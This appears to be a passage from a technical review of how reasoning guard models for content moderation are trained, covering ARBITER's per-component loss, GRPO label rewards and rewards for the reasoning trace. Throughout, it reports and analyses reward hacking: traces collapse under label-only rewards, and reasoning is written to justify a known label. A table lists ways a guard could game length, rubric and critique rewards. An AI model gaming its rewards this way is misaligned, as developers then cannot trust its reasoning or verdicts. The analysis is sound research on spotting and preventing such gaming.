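The simplest alternative is to have the teacher judge each item without seeing the label and keep only the traces that end in the correct verdict. Each remaining trace is then an attempt to reach a verdict that the teacher did not know in advance. However, the developer loses every item the teacher gets wrong. Some of these are mislabelled and better dropped, but the rest are the hard cases from which a student has most to learn. GuardReasoner's preference training selects in a similar way from the student's outputs, which the student writes without seeing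 the label, so it may undo some of the first stage's bias. Both methods can keep a bad argument that happens to end in the correct verdict.

Developers can also keep the label in the teacher's prompt and restrict or check the explanation it writes. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), a paper on text classification in general, showed the teacher the correct answer but did not let it state that answer in the explanation. The student then cannot simply copy the verdict from the trace, although the teacher still wrote the explanation to justify that verdict. Wang and colleagues also showed the teacher the correct decision, then discarded traces that had little basis in the policy or failed to justify the decision. With a strict judge, this filter would catch the invented confrontation on the subway, but it could still pass a well-argued defence of a wrong label.

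A third option is to have the student's own base model write the traces. This avoids the cost of a large teacher and any biases it would pass on, and the student does not have to learn another model's style, but the traces contain the base model's mistakes. ARBITER, the guard that Islam and colleagues introduced in July 2026, uses this approach, with a trace structure and training loss meant to make up for those mistakes.

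### ARBITER: a case for each side

ARBITER writes the strongest plausible case that a prompt is safe, then the strongest plausible case that it is unsafe, and then a deliberation that compares them. The verdict comes last. Islam and colleagues built it to check prompts to chatbots, but applied to the forum post its output would look something like this:

```
Safe hypothesis: The member is sharing spare plants, and two euros
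may only cover the cost of the pot.
Unsafe hypothesis: The post names a price and invites buyers to
get in touch.
Deliberation: The rule allows gifts, but a gift has no price.
The unsafe reading fits the post better.
Winner: unsafe
{"label": "unsafe", "explanation": ["two euros a pot"]}
```

The team generated the training examples with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model they later fine-tuned. The model received the prompt without the label and generated the two hypotheses separately, so neither could influence the other. It then received both hypotheses in random order and generated the deliberation. Each hypothesis is at most 24 tokens long, and the deliberation is at most 40.

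Islam and colleagues used the correct label only after the trace, to set the winner and the label in the final answer. The answer also lists the phrases that make a prompt unsafe, and they separately tested whether the verdict depends on those phrases. If the base model's deliberation favoured the wrong side, the training example contradicts itself. For example, an argument for "safe" may be followed by the winner "unsafe". To counter this, they added a training term that moves the model's internal representation of the deliberation closer to its representation of the hypothesis that matches the correct label.

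### How a long trace dilutes the label

Fine-tuning normally averages the loss over every token in the example. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing. Since every token counts equally, a long trace can contribute more to the loss than the verdict does.

Suppose an example has 200 trace tokens and one label token. The trace tokens have an average loss of 0.5, and the label has a loss of 2.0, which means that the model gave the correct label a probability of only about 14%. The standard loss is:

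(200 × 0.5 + 2.0) / 201 = 0.507

The label accounts for 2% of the total loss, so if the model learned to predict it perfectly, the loss would fall only to 0.498. The loss would fall just as far if the average loss on the trace tokens went from 0.50 to 0.49, for example through slightly better guesses at the teacher's phrasing.

ARBITER's training loss first averages within each component of the output, and then adds the averages:

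200 × 0.5 / 200 + 2.0 = 2.5

Now the label accounts for 80% of the loss, and learning it perfectly would reduce the total from 2.5 to 0.5. The length of the trace no longer matters, because a trace of 2,000 tokens with the same average loss would also contribute 0.5. Islam and colleagues then multiply each component by a weight: 1.0 for the label and the evidence phrases, 0.5 for the winner, and 0.1 for the trace and the fixed formatting. In the example, these weights would raise the label's share to about 98%. The weights seem to matter little. On AEGIS2.0's development set, F1 was 88.11 with every weight at 1.0 and 87.93 with ARBITER's weights.

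### What ARBITER's ablation supports

The team compared ARBITER with versions that lacked the two hypotheses, the new loss or the whole trace. In the table below, "simple" traces are ordinary reasoning without the two hypotheses. All the guards were trained on AEGIS2.0, and the scores are F1 for unsafe prompts.

| Test set | No trace, standard loss | Simple trace, standard loss | Simple trace, per-component loss | Two hypotheses, standard loss | Two hypotheses, per-component loss (ARBITER) |
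|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (new to the guard) | 71.53 | 58.72 | 70.44 | 68.56 | 71.85 |
| AEGIS2.0 (in-domain) | 83.94 | 83.63 | 86.77 | 77.83 | 87.09 |

On ToxicChat, training on simple traces with the standard loss lowered the guard's score by 12.8 points, and switching to the per-component loss recovered 11.7 of them. With that loss, the two hypotheses added 1.4 points on ToxicChat and 0.3 on AEGIS2.0. Most of ARBITER's advantage over ordinary training on traces therefore comes from the loss. The per-component loss also improved 17 of 18 scores for each kind of trace across three training sets and three test sets, counting both labels and evidence phrases.

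The case for having a trace at all is weaker. ARBITER leads the guard without one by only 0.32 points on ToxicChat, where ARBITER's score had a standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs. The in-domain lead is larger, at 3.15 points, but the guard without a trace had to be trained with the standard loss. Like ARBITER's, its output contains formatting and evidence phrases as well as the label, so the new loss might have helped it too. The ablation didn't test this, so it cannot separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of the loss. Results from the other training sets are mixed. After training on WildGuardMix, the guard without a trace scored higher on ToxicChat (71.92 to 68.76), while after training on ToxicChat, ARBITER scored higher on AEGIS2.0 (80.06 to 73.74).

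Dilution probably doesn't fully explain why the standard loss did so badly. GuardReasoner also trained with a standard loss, and its outputs run to about 260 tokens, far more than ARBITER's, yet it shows no comparable collapse. The difference may be due to whether the model that wrote the traces saw the label. GPT-4o did, so its traces support the correct verdict, and a student that learns them also learns the verdict. When a base model writes without the label, some of its traces support the wrong verdict, and only the few tokens after the trace correct them. If so, averaging the loss by component should help most when developers hide the label from the teacher.

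That remedy may loosen the connection between the trace and the verdict. Two annotators read 200 of ARBITER's outputs on AEGIS2.0 and found that the deliberation favoured the correct side in about 80% of them. Given the error rates on the full test set, the final label should be right in about 86% of a sample with the same balance of safe and unsafe prompts. The deliberation and label agreed in about 85% of the outputs. So the guard sometimes reached the right verdict even though its deliberation did not favour it. Some of these deliberations may have reached the 40-token limit before choosing a side.

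In October the same team introduced LR-Guard, which replaces the written trace with 32 learned tokens that the model processes in a single pass (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*). Training pulls the internal representations of these tokens towards those of ARBITER's hypotheses and deliberation. When ARBITER gets the label wrong, training excludes its deliberation and verdict but keeps its two hypotheses at a quarter of their usual weight. LR-Guard scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine combinations of training and test set, although every difference was under 1.5 points, and it ran 19 times faster on single inputs. As with THINKGUARD, the traces seem to help mainly as training targets.

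### Verdict after the trace or before the explanation

GuardReasoner and ARBITER give the verdict after the trace. THINKGUARD gives the verdict first, then the categories of violation, then the critique. *SCOTT* (2023), a paper on training small models to answer questions with reasons, rejects putting the answer before the explanation because the explanation then has no effect on the answer.

Wen and colleagues nevertheless got better results with the verdict first. They trained the same model on 15,000 examples in each order. On BeaverTails, accuracy was 81.2% with the verdict first and 78.1% with the explanation first. F1 hardly differed, at 82.3 and 81.7, but macro F1, which averages the scores across categories of harm, was 76.4 and 69.3. They describe the advantage as consistent, but with 9,000 examples the explanation-first model had the higher F1, at 71.0 compared with 69.9.

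The teacher's knowledge of the label might explain the difference. Dilution cannot explain it, because the output contains the same tokens in either order. When a critique written to justify "unsafe" comes first, the student can predict the label from the critique, so it learns little about the content from the label token. When the label comes first, the student has to predict it from the conversation. The explanation-first guard also has to rely on its own critiques in use, although it was trained only on the teacher's.

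Training on explanations can still influence a guard model that gives its verdict first. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) examined how early in a network's layers the correct label becomes likely. In models trained with the reasoning after the label, the label's probability had passed 0.6 by layer 32 for 80% of correct predictions. The same share reached that level by layer 39 in models trained with the reasoning first, and by layer 44 in models trained without reasoning.

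The verdict-first order is therefore a reasonable choice for a guard that will only have supervised training. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning has more reason to put the trace first, because a reward based on the label can favour traces that lead to correct verdicts only if the verdict comes after the trace.

### Reinforcement learning with or without a cold start

RSafe's developers skipped the cold start, but more developers use one than skip it. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), for instance, describes a guard for text, images, video and audio that first learns from examples to write its reasoning inside tags and its result after them.

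Liu and colleagues at Meta compared reinforcement learning with and without a cold start. Without one, the model became worse at following instructions during training and produced traces that lacked structure, went off topic or broke the stated constraints, even though the prompts set out the review steps and answer fields. With a cold start, the traces stayed coherent but contained more factual errors. The model argued for the correct label in a plausible, orderly way, but the policy in the prompt did not support its arguments.

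For the second result, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised hallucination detector checked the traces for factual errors, but they can find few errors in a trace that makes few claims. Liu and colleagues make this point about short traces, and it may also apply to off-topic ones. Some of the additional errors after a cold start could come from traces that make more claims about the policy. Counting errors per claim would help to settle this.

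The same study still reports strong accuracy from reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples, and found that a very large supervised stage left less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model. A developer can reasonably try skipping the cold start if nobody will read the traces, but including one is safer if moderators or users will read them. The cold start can be small, since the guard models that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on 5,000 traces nearly matched those trained on the full dataset.

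The Meta study did not compare sources of traces for the cold start. Traces written to defend a known label seem likely to encourage the unsupported arguments the study found, because the model learns the same habit from them before the reward reinforces it. A developer could test this by preparing two cold starts from the same items, one with the label in the teacher's prompt and one without. The developer would then run the same reinforcement learning on both and check the policy claims in the resulting traces.

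## Training with a reward for the correct label

All the developers discussed here use the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO, and start from the label and format rewards. These rewards can improve verdicts a great deal with few labels, but they don't favour useful traces over useless ones. In two of the studies below, the traces got shorter during training.

### How GRPO scores a group of rollouts

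For each post, the guard writes several rollouts, and a program gives each one a reward. GRPO then compares the rewards within the group. If R_i is the reward of rollout i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of text in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of text in rollouts with a negative one. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward for each input. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory.

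Suppose the guard generates eight rollouts for the seedlings post on the gardening forum. Five end in "unsafe", the reference label, so they get a reward of 1. The other three get 0.

- Mean: 5/8 = 0.625
- Standard deviation: √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484
- Advantage of a correct rollout: (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77
- Advantage of a wrong rollout: (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 = −1.29

The rarer outcome gets the advantage with the larger magnitude. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the guard learns nothing from the post.

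Most developers also limit how much one update can change the model. Clipping stops an update from pushing a probability further once that probability has changed by a set share, often 20%. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the guard's outputs drift from those of a fixed earlier version. Liu and colleagues at Meta found that dropping the penalty consistently improved their results.

Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage. One of the five correct traces might quote the rule and point to the price, while another claims that the forum bans all mention of money, and both get +0.77. A trace that reaches the wrong label might identify the price and quote the rule correctly, then decide that two euros only covers the pot. Its correct sentences get −1.29 along with the rest.

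### RSafe: ten thousand labels and no example traces

RSafe is close to the plainest version of this method. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 public examples, half of them harmful. The instructions list 18 categories of unsafe content and tell the model to reason inside tags before giving its verdict in a marked box. The reward is

reward = α × format + (1 − α) × label

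Here "format" is 1 if the output has the required structure, and "label" is 1 if the verdict also matches the reference. A rollout therefore gets 0, α or 1. Once every rollout in a group has the right format, subtracting the mean cancels the format reward, so any remaining difference in reward depends only on the verdict.

RSafe subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. In the group of eight above, the advantages would be +0.375 and −0.625. Leaving out the division gives less weight to posts on which the guard is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

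The paper compares RSafe with a version that had no reinforcement learning and a version that had no reasoning. The scores are F1.

| Test set | No reinforcement learning | No reasoning | RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 66.8 | 65.2 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Aegis | 81.9 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 84.0 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| BeaverTails | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| XSTest replies | 37.4 | 47.4 | 81.6 |

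Reinforcement learning clearly helped. Part of the gain comes from familiar test data, since the training examples include items from ToxicChat, Aegis, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. On OpenAI's set, which contributed no training examples, F1 rose by only 0.6 points. XSTest, which tests for false alarms, contributed none either and had by far the largest gain. However, Zheng and colleagues had added training examples that target the same problem, taken from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

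The "no reasoning" column is harder to interpret because Zheng and colleagues do not describe how they trained that version. If it had the same reinforcement learning without a trace, it would provide the comparison that research on moderation otherwise lacks, and the result would strongly favour traces. But it may be the base model answering directly, since on three of the six tests it scores within a point of the version without reinforcement learning. Even if they did train it with GRPO, using RSafe's four rollouts per input would be a poor way to train a label-only guard. A guard that gives the correct one-word answer 95% of the time would produce four identical answers on about 81% of inputs and learn nothing from them.

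RSafe has a higher F1 than GuardReasoner 8B on four of the six tests, although GuardReasoner was trained on more than twelve times as many examples, all with traces from GPT-4o. The two have different base models, so the method may not fully explain RSafe's higher scores. On WildGuardTest, which was not in RSafe's training data, RSafe scored 77.2, the same as an 8B Llama Guard. When the instructions listed that dataset's own categories of harm, RSafe's score rose to 82.3 without further training.

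The label reward can miss a contradiction between the reasoning and the verdict, as one of the paper's test cases shows. A user asks for Superman's home address, which the dataset labels unsafe as a request for private information. RSafe's trace describes Superman as fictional and identifies no violation of any category, but the printed verdict is "unsafe". The verdict may be a misprint, because the accompanying analysis treats the case as one that RSafe missed. Still, a guard that produced this output during training would get the full reward, because the format and label are both correct.

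### GuardReasoner-VL: hard examples and a length term

Because GuardReasoner-VL had a large cold start, Liu and colleagues wanted examples that the guard had not already mastered. They ran it four times on each of its 123,000 training items and kept only the items it got wrong every time. These items can still be useful in GRPO. If the guard has a 10% chance of getting an item right, it will fail all four attempts about two-thirds of the time, but at least one of the 16 rollouts used in training will succeed about 81% of the time.

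Many of these items may have the wrong label, as the relabelling of GuardReasoner's apparent errors suggests. If only one rollout in 16 matches a mistaken label, a plain label reward gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87, so the guard learns most strongly from the one wrong answer.

The team made a fifth of the training data by joining pairs of these hard items. They combined the texts, merged the images and labelled the result harmful if either item was harmful. On the gardening forum, an example would be joining a post that gives away tomato seedlings to one that sells rose bushes. The guard has to find the sale in the longer text, and nobody has to write a new label. Pairing also makes harmful examples more common. If half the original items are harmful, about three-quarters of random pairs will be.

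The guard gives one verdict on the user's prompt and another on the chatbot's reply. Its basic reward is

safety reward = format × (0.5 × prompt verdict + 0.5 × reply verdict)

where each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Liu and colleagues then add the length of the trace:

reward = (safety reward − 1) / min(length, β)²

Length ranges from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. If both verdicts are correct, the numerator is zero, so the reward is zero at any length. If both are wrong, a trace of length 0.5 gets a reward of −4 and one of length 0.1 gets −100. Length therefore affects the reward only when the guard makes a mistake, and the penalty is far larger for short traces than for long ones.

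This can make training reinforce a wrong answer because another wrong answer in the group was much shorter. Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct and get 0, while a short wrong one gets −100 and a long wrong one gets −4. The group mean is −13 and the standard deviation is about 33. The short wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.64, but the long one gets +0.27, not far below the +0.40 for a correct rollout. In a group like this, the long wrong rollout gets a positive advantage when its trace is more than about 2.6 times as long as the other wrong one.

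For the main model, β is 1, so the cap has no effect. For GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, a version that uses fewer tokens, β is 1/6, so writing beyond a sixth of the maximum length does not reduce the penalty any further.

| Model | Average F1 | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 77.65 | 213 |
| Eco 3B | 77.27 | 187 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 78.33 | 208 |
| Eco 7B | 77.22 | 180 |

Cutting the output by 12 to 14% lowered performance by 0.4 to 1.1 points. During training, the main 7B model's traces kept getting longer, while the Eco version's grew slightly and then levelled off.

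Liu and colleagues report that F1 fell when they removed the joined examples, the length term, or a clipping limit that tightens during training. By their formula, the limit would fall from 0.2 to about 0.02 by step 20 of a 100-step run. The ablations test whether each feature improves verdicts, but not whether the longer traces contain better reasoning.

### What Meta gained from a few hundred labels

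Expert labels are expensive at Meta. Training new reviewers takes a couple of months, and they then produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much. A method that needs fewer labels is therefore valuable even if it uses much more computing power.

Liu and colleagues at Meta tested GRPO on three moderation tasks from the company's production data. A guard trained only with GRPO on a few hundred examples often matched or beat one with supervised training on tens of thousands. The first task used 661 examples for reinforcement learning and the third used 200. Reinforcement learning after supervised training on thousands of examples typically raised recall at 90% precision by 5 to 15 points.

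Reinforcement learning was reportedly at least ten times as data-efficient as supervised training, but part of that advantage may come from the examples rather than the method. The team chose the reinforcement learning examples in the same way as the ground-truth set, so they were of high quality and resembled the standard by which the team judged the guards. The larger supervised set may have had noisier labels or a different mix of content. Supervised training on the same few hundred examples would show how much of the advantage comes from the method.

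The team then asked which examples the guard learned from. They ran Qwen3-8B six times on each of 677 examples from the first task. They called an example easy if all six verdicts were right, hard if all were wrong, and a disagreement if they were mixed.

| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 |

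Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked as well as training on the full set. GRPO's formula explains most of this result. When all the rollouts for an example are right, or all are wrong, the advantages are zero, so at the start of training, examples with both right and wrong rollouts provide nearly all of the signal. (The reported counts do not quite add up, since 76 hard, 61 disagreement and 566 easy examples make 703.)

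Liu and colleagues also conclude that removing the hard examples consistently improves performance, but their figures do not show this. Removing only the hard examples changed F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, well within the margin of error. So the results don't settle whether GuardReasoner-VL's developers were wrong to train on items their guard always failed.

The filter could save more labelling than it did in the experiment. Meta had labels for all 677 examples, but checking whether six verdicts disagree requires no labels. A developer could run the guard on unlabelled posts and ask experts to label only those where its verdicts disagree.

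Group size also mattered. On the first task, the score was 0.17 with 8 rollouts, 0.31 with 32, 0.65 with 64 and 0.55 with 128. On the second task, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.64. Larger groups are more likely to contain both right and wrong verdicts. If the guard is right 95% of the time on some post, a group of 8 contains both 34% of the time, and a group of 64 does 96% of the time. Batch size had a similarly large effect on the first task, where recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 with a batch of 128 to 0.81 with 1,024 and 0.85 with 2,048. A developer who gets poor results from GRPO should probably check both settings before concluding that the reward is at fault.

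### Better reasoning or better selection?

Training may make a guard's verdicts more accurate without improving its reasoning, if the guard could already reach the right answer and now does so more often. Liu and colleagues at Meta tested this on the second task with two measures. Pass@N is the probability that at least one of N rollouts is correct, and maj@N is the probability that at least half are. Both equal accuracy when N is 1.

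Reinforcement learning after supervised training raised single-rollout accuracy from 0.72 to 0.82 and maj@32 from 0.77 to 0.83. This brought the new guard's majority verdicts much closer to the old guard's pass@N. The team attributes the gains to better selection, meaning that the guard became more consistent in giving answers it already gave some of the time. In this they follow earlier research that reached the same conclusion about language models in general.

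Training raised the guard's accuracy to 0.82. If the guard had only learned to always give the verdict it already gave most often on each post, its accuracy should have risen to about 0.77, the score for a majority vote of 32 rollouts. Its most common verdict must therefore have changed from wrong to right on some posts.

However, pass@N is a weak test when there are only two possible answers. A guard that gets a post right only 10% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one correct verdict in 32 rollouts. In mathematics, a correct answer among 32 attempts suggests that the model can solve the problem, because few wrong methods lead to the right number. For a guard, it may only show that the model sometimes outputs "safe" and sometimes "unsafe". To find out whether the guard could already reason its way to the verdict, someone would have to read the traces that came with those early correct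 answers and check whether their arguments are sound.

### What happens to the trace

The reasoning traces at Meta became much shorter when the reward depended on the final label. In a typical run they fell from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, often leaving an empty phrase or two before "True" or "False". Liu and colleagues describe this length collapse as reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the developer intended. The guard still did what the reward measured, though, since the reward depended only on whether the label was correct.

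The measured rate of factual errors fell at the same time, largely because shorter traces contain fewer claims. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, a trace with ten claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while a trace with two claims has about a 10% chance. The error rate per trace drops by three-quarters even though the guard is no more reliable on any single claim.

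According to the study, the remaining reasons were increasingly written to justify the correct label rather than drawn from the content. The judges were again Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hallucination detector, HHEM, which estimates whether a source text supports a statement. Liu and colleagues do not report checking either judge against human reviewers. HHEM may also be a poor fit for moderation, where a good trace has to go beyond its sources. For example, "A price makes this a sale" is a sensible inference, but it appears in neither the forum's rule nor the post.

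The fall in trace length is the most secure of these findings because measuring it does not require a judge. The judges' scores are reasonable evidence that shorter traces were not better grounded. The claim about justification is less secure, because a judge that reads only the text cannot determine whether the guard reached its verdict before writing its reasoning.

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues found the same pattern with memes in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (June 2026). They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on two datasets, one of hateful English memes and one of Arabic propaganda memes. The output length fell quickly while the reward kept rising, mostly on the Arabic memes.

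Kmainasi and colleagues' guard model writes a private reasoning trace, then a label, then an explanation for readers. The reward covered the format, the label, and the explanation's length and similarity to a reference text. In the runs where the trace got shorter, no part of the reward depended on the trace's content or length. Kmainasi and colleagues report that the model shortened or skipped the trace and still got a high reward.

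Losing this text seems to have had little effect on the verdicts. When the team added a reward for keeping traces above a minimum length, macro-F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.80 on the hateful memes and from 0.577 to 0.597 on the Arabic ones. Accuracy on the Arabic memes fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Why the label reward shortens traces

A label reward can indirectly preserve the trace if the guard needs the trace to get the label right. In a long calculation, a model that skips steps gets more wrong answers and loses reward. Many moderation decisions are easier than that. Suppose a guard is right 82% of the time with a full trace and 81% of the time with a single sentence. The full trace raises the average reward by only 0.01, a difference easily obscured by random variation in a small group of samples. If the guard were right only 60% of the time with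 the single sentence, the reward would strongly favour the full trace.

This explains why a trace can shrink without losing reward, but not why it does. A longer trace gives the guard more chances to switch from a correct verdict to a wrong one, exceed the length limit or break the format, and any of these would lower its average reward. The way GRPO distributes the advantage over a rollout may also contribute. A common version averages over the rollout's tokens, so each token in a correct 50-token trace is reinforced five times as strongly as each token in a correct 250-token trace. Tokens in short wrong traces are also penalised more strongly than those in long ones, so the net effect could be to shorten or lengthen traces. The Meta team changed its normalisation to reduce this kind of bias.

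Reasoning traces shrank in Kmainasi and colleagues' training, which kept a KL penalty, but grew in GuardReasoner-VL's, which had none. GuardReasoner-VL's reward also penalized short traces when the verdict was wrong. This is a more likely explanation for the difference than the KL penalty, although no experiment has isolated its effect.

Even when traces keep their length, a correct label is weak evidence of sound reasoning. With only two labels to choose from, unsound reasoning often reaches the correct one, and GRPO then reinforces it. Suppose half of a guard's traces are sound and reach the correct label 95% of the time, while the other half are unsound and reach it 60% of the time. Then 39% of the rewarded traces are unsound. In a task where unsound reasoning reached the correct answer only 5% of the time, the figure would be 5%.

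Research on question answering suggests that this does harm beyond the trace. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models a passage and a question about it. The passage supported 67% of the answers from one model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 6% of that model's traces were free of unsupported sentences. When the team counted only the steps that mattered most to the answer, 39% of traces were free of them. The team then took cases where the answer was correct but the trace contained a false step, and wrote new questions about that step. The model failed on 59% of them. This probably overstates the failure rate in ordinary use, because the team wrote five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors. Nie and colleagues also found that rewarding only the final answer made unsupported steps more common. On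 the gardening forum, a guard rewarded for flagging the seedlings because "the forum bans all mention of money" would be more likely to apply that invented rule to the next post about the price of compost.

Checking the steps directly would solve this, but in moderation a program can check only some of them. For the seedlings post, it could confirm that the text contains a price and that the trace quotes the rule accurately. But deciding whether two euros for a seedling and its pot counts as a sale takes judgement, so a person or another model has to provide the reward for that step.

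## Rewarding the reasoning itself

A label reward does not measure the quality of the trace, so some developers add rewards that depend on what the guard writes before its verdict. They want to prevent length collapse, give readers better reasons or improve accuracy. The table lists five such rewards and a way to earn each one without reasoning better.

| Reward | What it measures | Who or what measures it | How a guard could game it |
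|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The size of the trace | A program | Add filler |
| Rubric | How well the trace meets fixed criteria | A judge model or a person | Write what the judge tends to approve |
| Critique | How well the trace meets principles chosen for the case | A judge model that has the correct label | Write a persuasive defence of the likely label |
| Decision sharpness | How sure the guard is of its verdict after the trace | The guard's own probabilities | Decide before reasoning, or state the verdict early |
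| Dependence | Whether the verdict changes when some or all of the trace is missing | A second run of the guard | Start from a wrong first guess |

### Length

Length rewards are easy to compute, but developers disagree about which length to reward. Liu and colleagues at Meta reward traces that fall within a target range. Kmainasi and colleagues set only a minimum in their study of memes. *GuardReasoner-Omni* rewards short traces only when the verdict is right, so the guard can still reason at length about content it gets wrong.

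The reward in the meme study is 1 for any trace of at least 150 units. For a shorter trace of length L, it is

exp(−(L − 150)² / (2 × 50²))

A trace of length 100 therefore gets 0.61, one of length 50 gets 0.14 and an empty one gets 0.01. This reward makes up 10% of the total, while the label makes up 35%. An empty trace lowers the guard's total reward by about 0.10, which is enough to matter when the verdict would be the same with or without reasoning.

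The minimum kept traces from collapsing, but macro-F1 rose by only 1 to 2 points. Kmainasi and colleagues' significance tests do not show whether the length reward caused this gain, because they compare each guard with its supervised starting point, not with a guard trained by the same reinforcement learning without the length reward. The guard's explanations for readers scored the same with and without that reward.

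Those explanations have their own reward, worth 12% of the total, which uses METEOR to measure how closely they match the wording of a reference. The explanation comes after the label, so it cannot affect the verdict on that meme. Word matching is also a crude test of reasoning. "The post offers seedlings as a gift" shares most of its words with "The post offers seedlings for sale", but the two support opposite verdicts.

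A length reward has the same weakness, since a program that counts words would give the full reward to 150 words unrelated to the content being moderated.

### Meta's four-part reward

Meta's reward gives equal weight to four scores for label, format, length and rubric. The rubric score uses a judge model or human annotations to assess whether the trace follows the instructions, agrees with the policy and applies the task's criteria correctly. In a profile-matching task, for instance, the judge checks whether the trace compares the two profile images correctly. The result is a single number for the whole output.

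Liu and colleagues tested the parts on the first of their three moderation tasks. The table gives F1 with the reported intervals.

| Rewards | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Label, format and length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| All four | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The length reward did not improve Qwen3-8B. It raised F1 by 0.07 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but that gain came entirely from recall, which rose from 0.49 to 0.67 while precision fell from 0.46 to 0.45. These figures imply that the guard flagged about 40% more content. The reward may simply have made it more likely to label content "unsafe", which an operator could also achieve by lowering the threshold.

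The rubric reward has better support, because adding it raised precision and recall for both models, which a lower threshold alone would not normally do. The intervals overlap, even between the first and last rows, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, particularly since both models improved and the guards may have been tested on the same posts. The result is promising evidence of a gain of uncertain size.

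That gain may also be smaller for a well-tuned guard. Qwen3-8B reached an F1 of 0.87 on the first task in the same study's experiment on choosing training examples. Different test data or training settings could explain the gap between 0.87 and 0.61, but a rubric that helps a guard scoring 0.49 may help one scoring 0.87 much less. On the third task, where the rubric scores could be checked against human annotations, the rubric reward raised the area under the precision–recall curve by 4%.

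Liu and colleagues also observed that the label reward soon levelled off while the rubric score kept rising for most of training. They interpret this as the guard learning more about the structure of the task. But the scores would follow the same pattern if the guard were learning the judge's preferences, so the F1 scores are better evidence.

Larger groups of rollouts gave Meta much better results on the first task, but the judge has to grade every rollout on every criterion. With 64 rollouts and five criteria, one post requires 320 judgments. The team says the judge's capacity limits the group size, so a developer who adds a rubric may have to give up some of the benefit of larger groups.

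### When a good trace outweighs a wrong verdict

Adding the four scores together can reward a wrong verdict more than a right one. For example, if the guard writes two rollouts about the seedlings post, one that wrongly concludes "safe" after a polished trace can score higher than one that correctly concludes "unsafe" after a few uninformative words.

| Rollout | Label | Format | Length | Rubric | Total reward |
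|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict, polished trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.725 |
| Right verdict, terse trace | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

If a group contained only these two rollouts, GRPO would raise the probability of the wrong verdict. With equal weights and correct formatting, this happens whenever the wrong rollout's combined length and rubric reward exceeds the correct rollout's by more than 1. The rubric alone cannot produce a gap that large when both traces are within the target length, so the risk is greatest while trace lengths still vary a lot.

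Choosing different weights can prevent the reversal. In the meme study, the weights for the two length rewards and the METEOR reward add up to 0.30, less than the 0.35 for the label, so a right verdict always scores higher than a wrong one with the same formatting.

Weights do not help when every verdict in a group is wrong. If one of eight wrong rollouts has a better trace and the other seven all score the same, the better one gets an advantage of +2.65, and the guard learns to argue more persuasively for the wrong verdict. A developer can avoid this by rewarding the trace only when the verdict is right. Under Meta's weights, the polished rollout above would then get 0.25 instead of 0.725, and rewards within a group of wrong verdicts could differ only because of formatting.

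Research on reasoning outside moderation has used several versions of this gate. *H²R* (2026), on mathematics, sets the reasoning score to zero whenever the answer is wrong. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received high reasoning scores, partly because a model could copy the conclusion it had to prove and surround it with invalid steps. *StructReward* (2026), on reasoning about images and text, uses this formula:

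reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × right + 0.75 × right × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

"Right" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, "steps" measures the match with a reference solution, and "consistency" measures whether the last step agrees with the answer. A wrong answer earns at most 0.10 and a right one at least 0.25, which better steps can raise considerably.

*SAIL-RL* (2025) describes a stricter version that multiplies three scores: whether the model was right to reason at all, the quality of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. If any of them is zero, only the format reward remains. So when the judge rejects the reasoning behind a correct answer, even by mistake, training treats the answer as if it were wrong.

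In moderation, *AdaGuard* likewise multiplies the reward for correctness by a judge's score for the trace. Multiplying causes a problem if wrong verdicts have negative rewards, because a low trace score then shrinks the penalty. *AdaGuard* also normalises each type of reward separately within the group before combining them, so that a reward that varies widely, such as the one for formatting, doesn't dominate the others.

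Gating works less well for guard models than for mathematics. With only two possible verdicts, many traces with unsound reasoning still reach the correct one and pass the gate. If the reference label is wrong, the gate withholds the reward from sound reasoning and gives it to reasoning that defends the wrong label.

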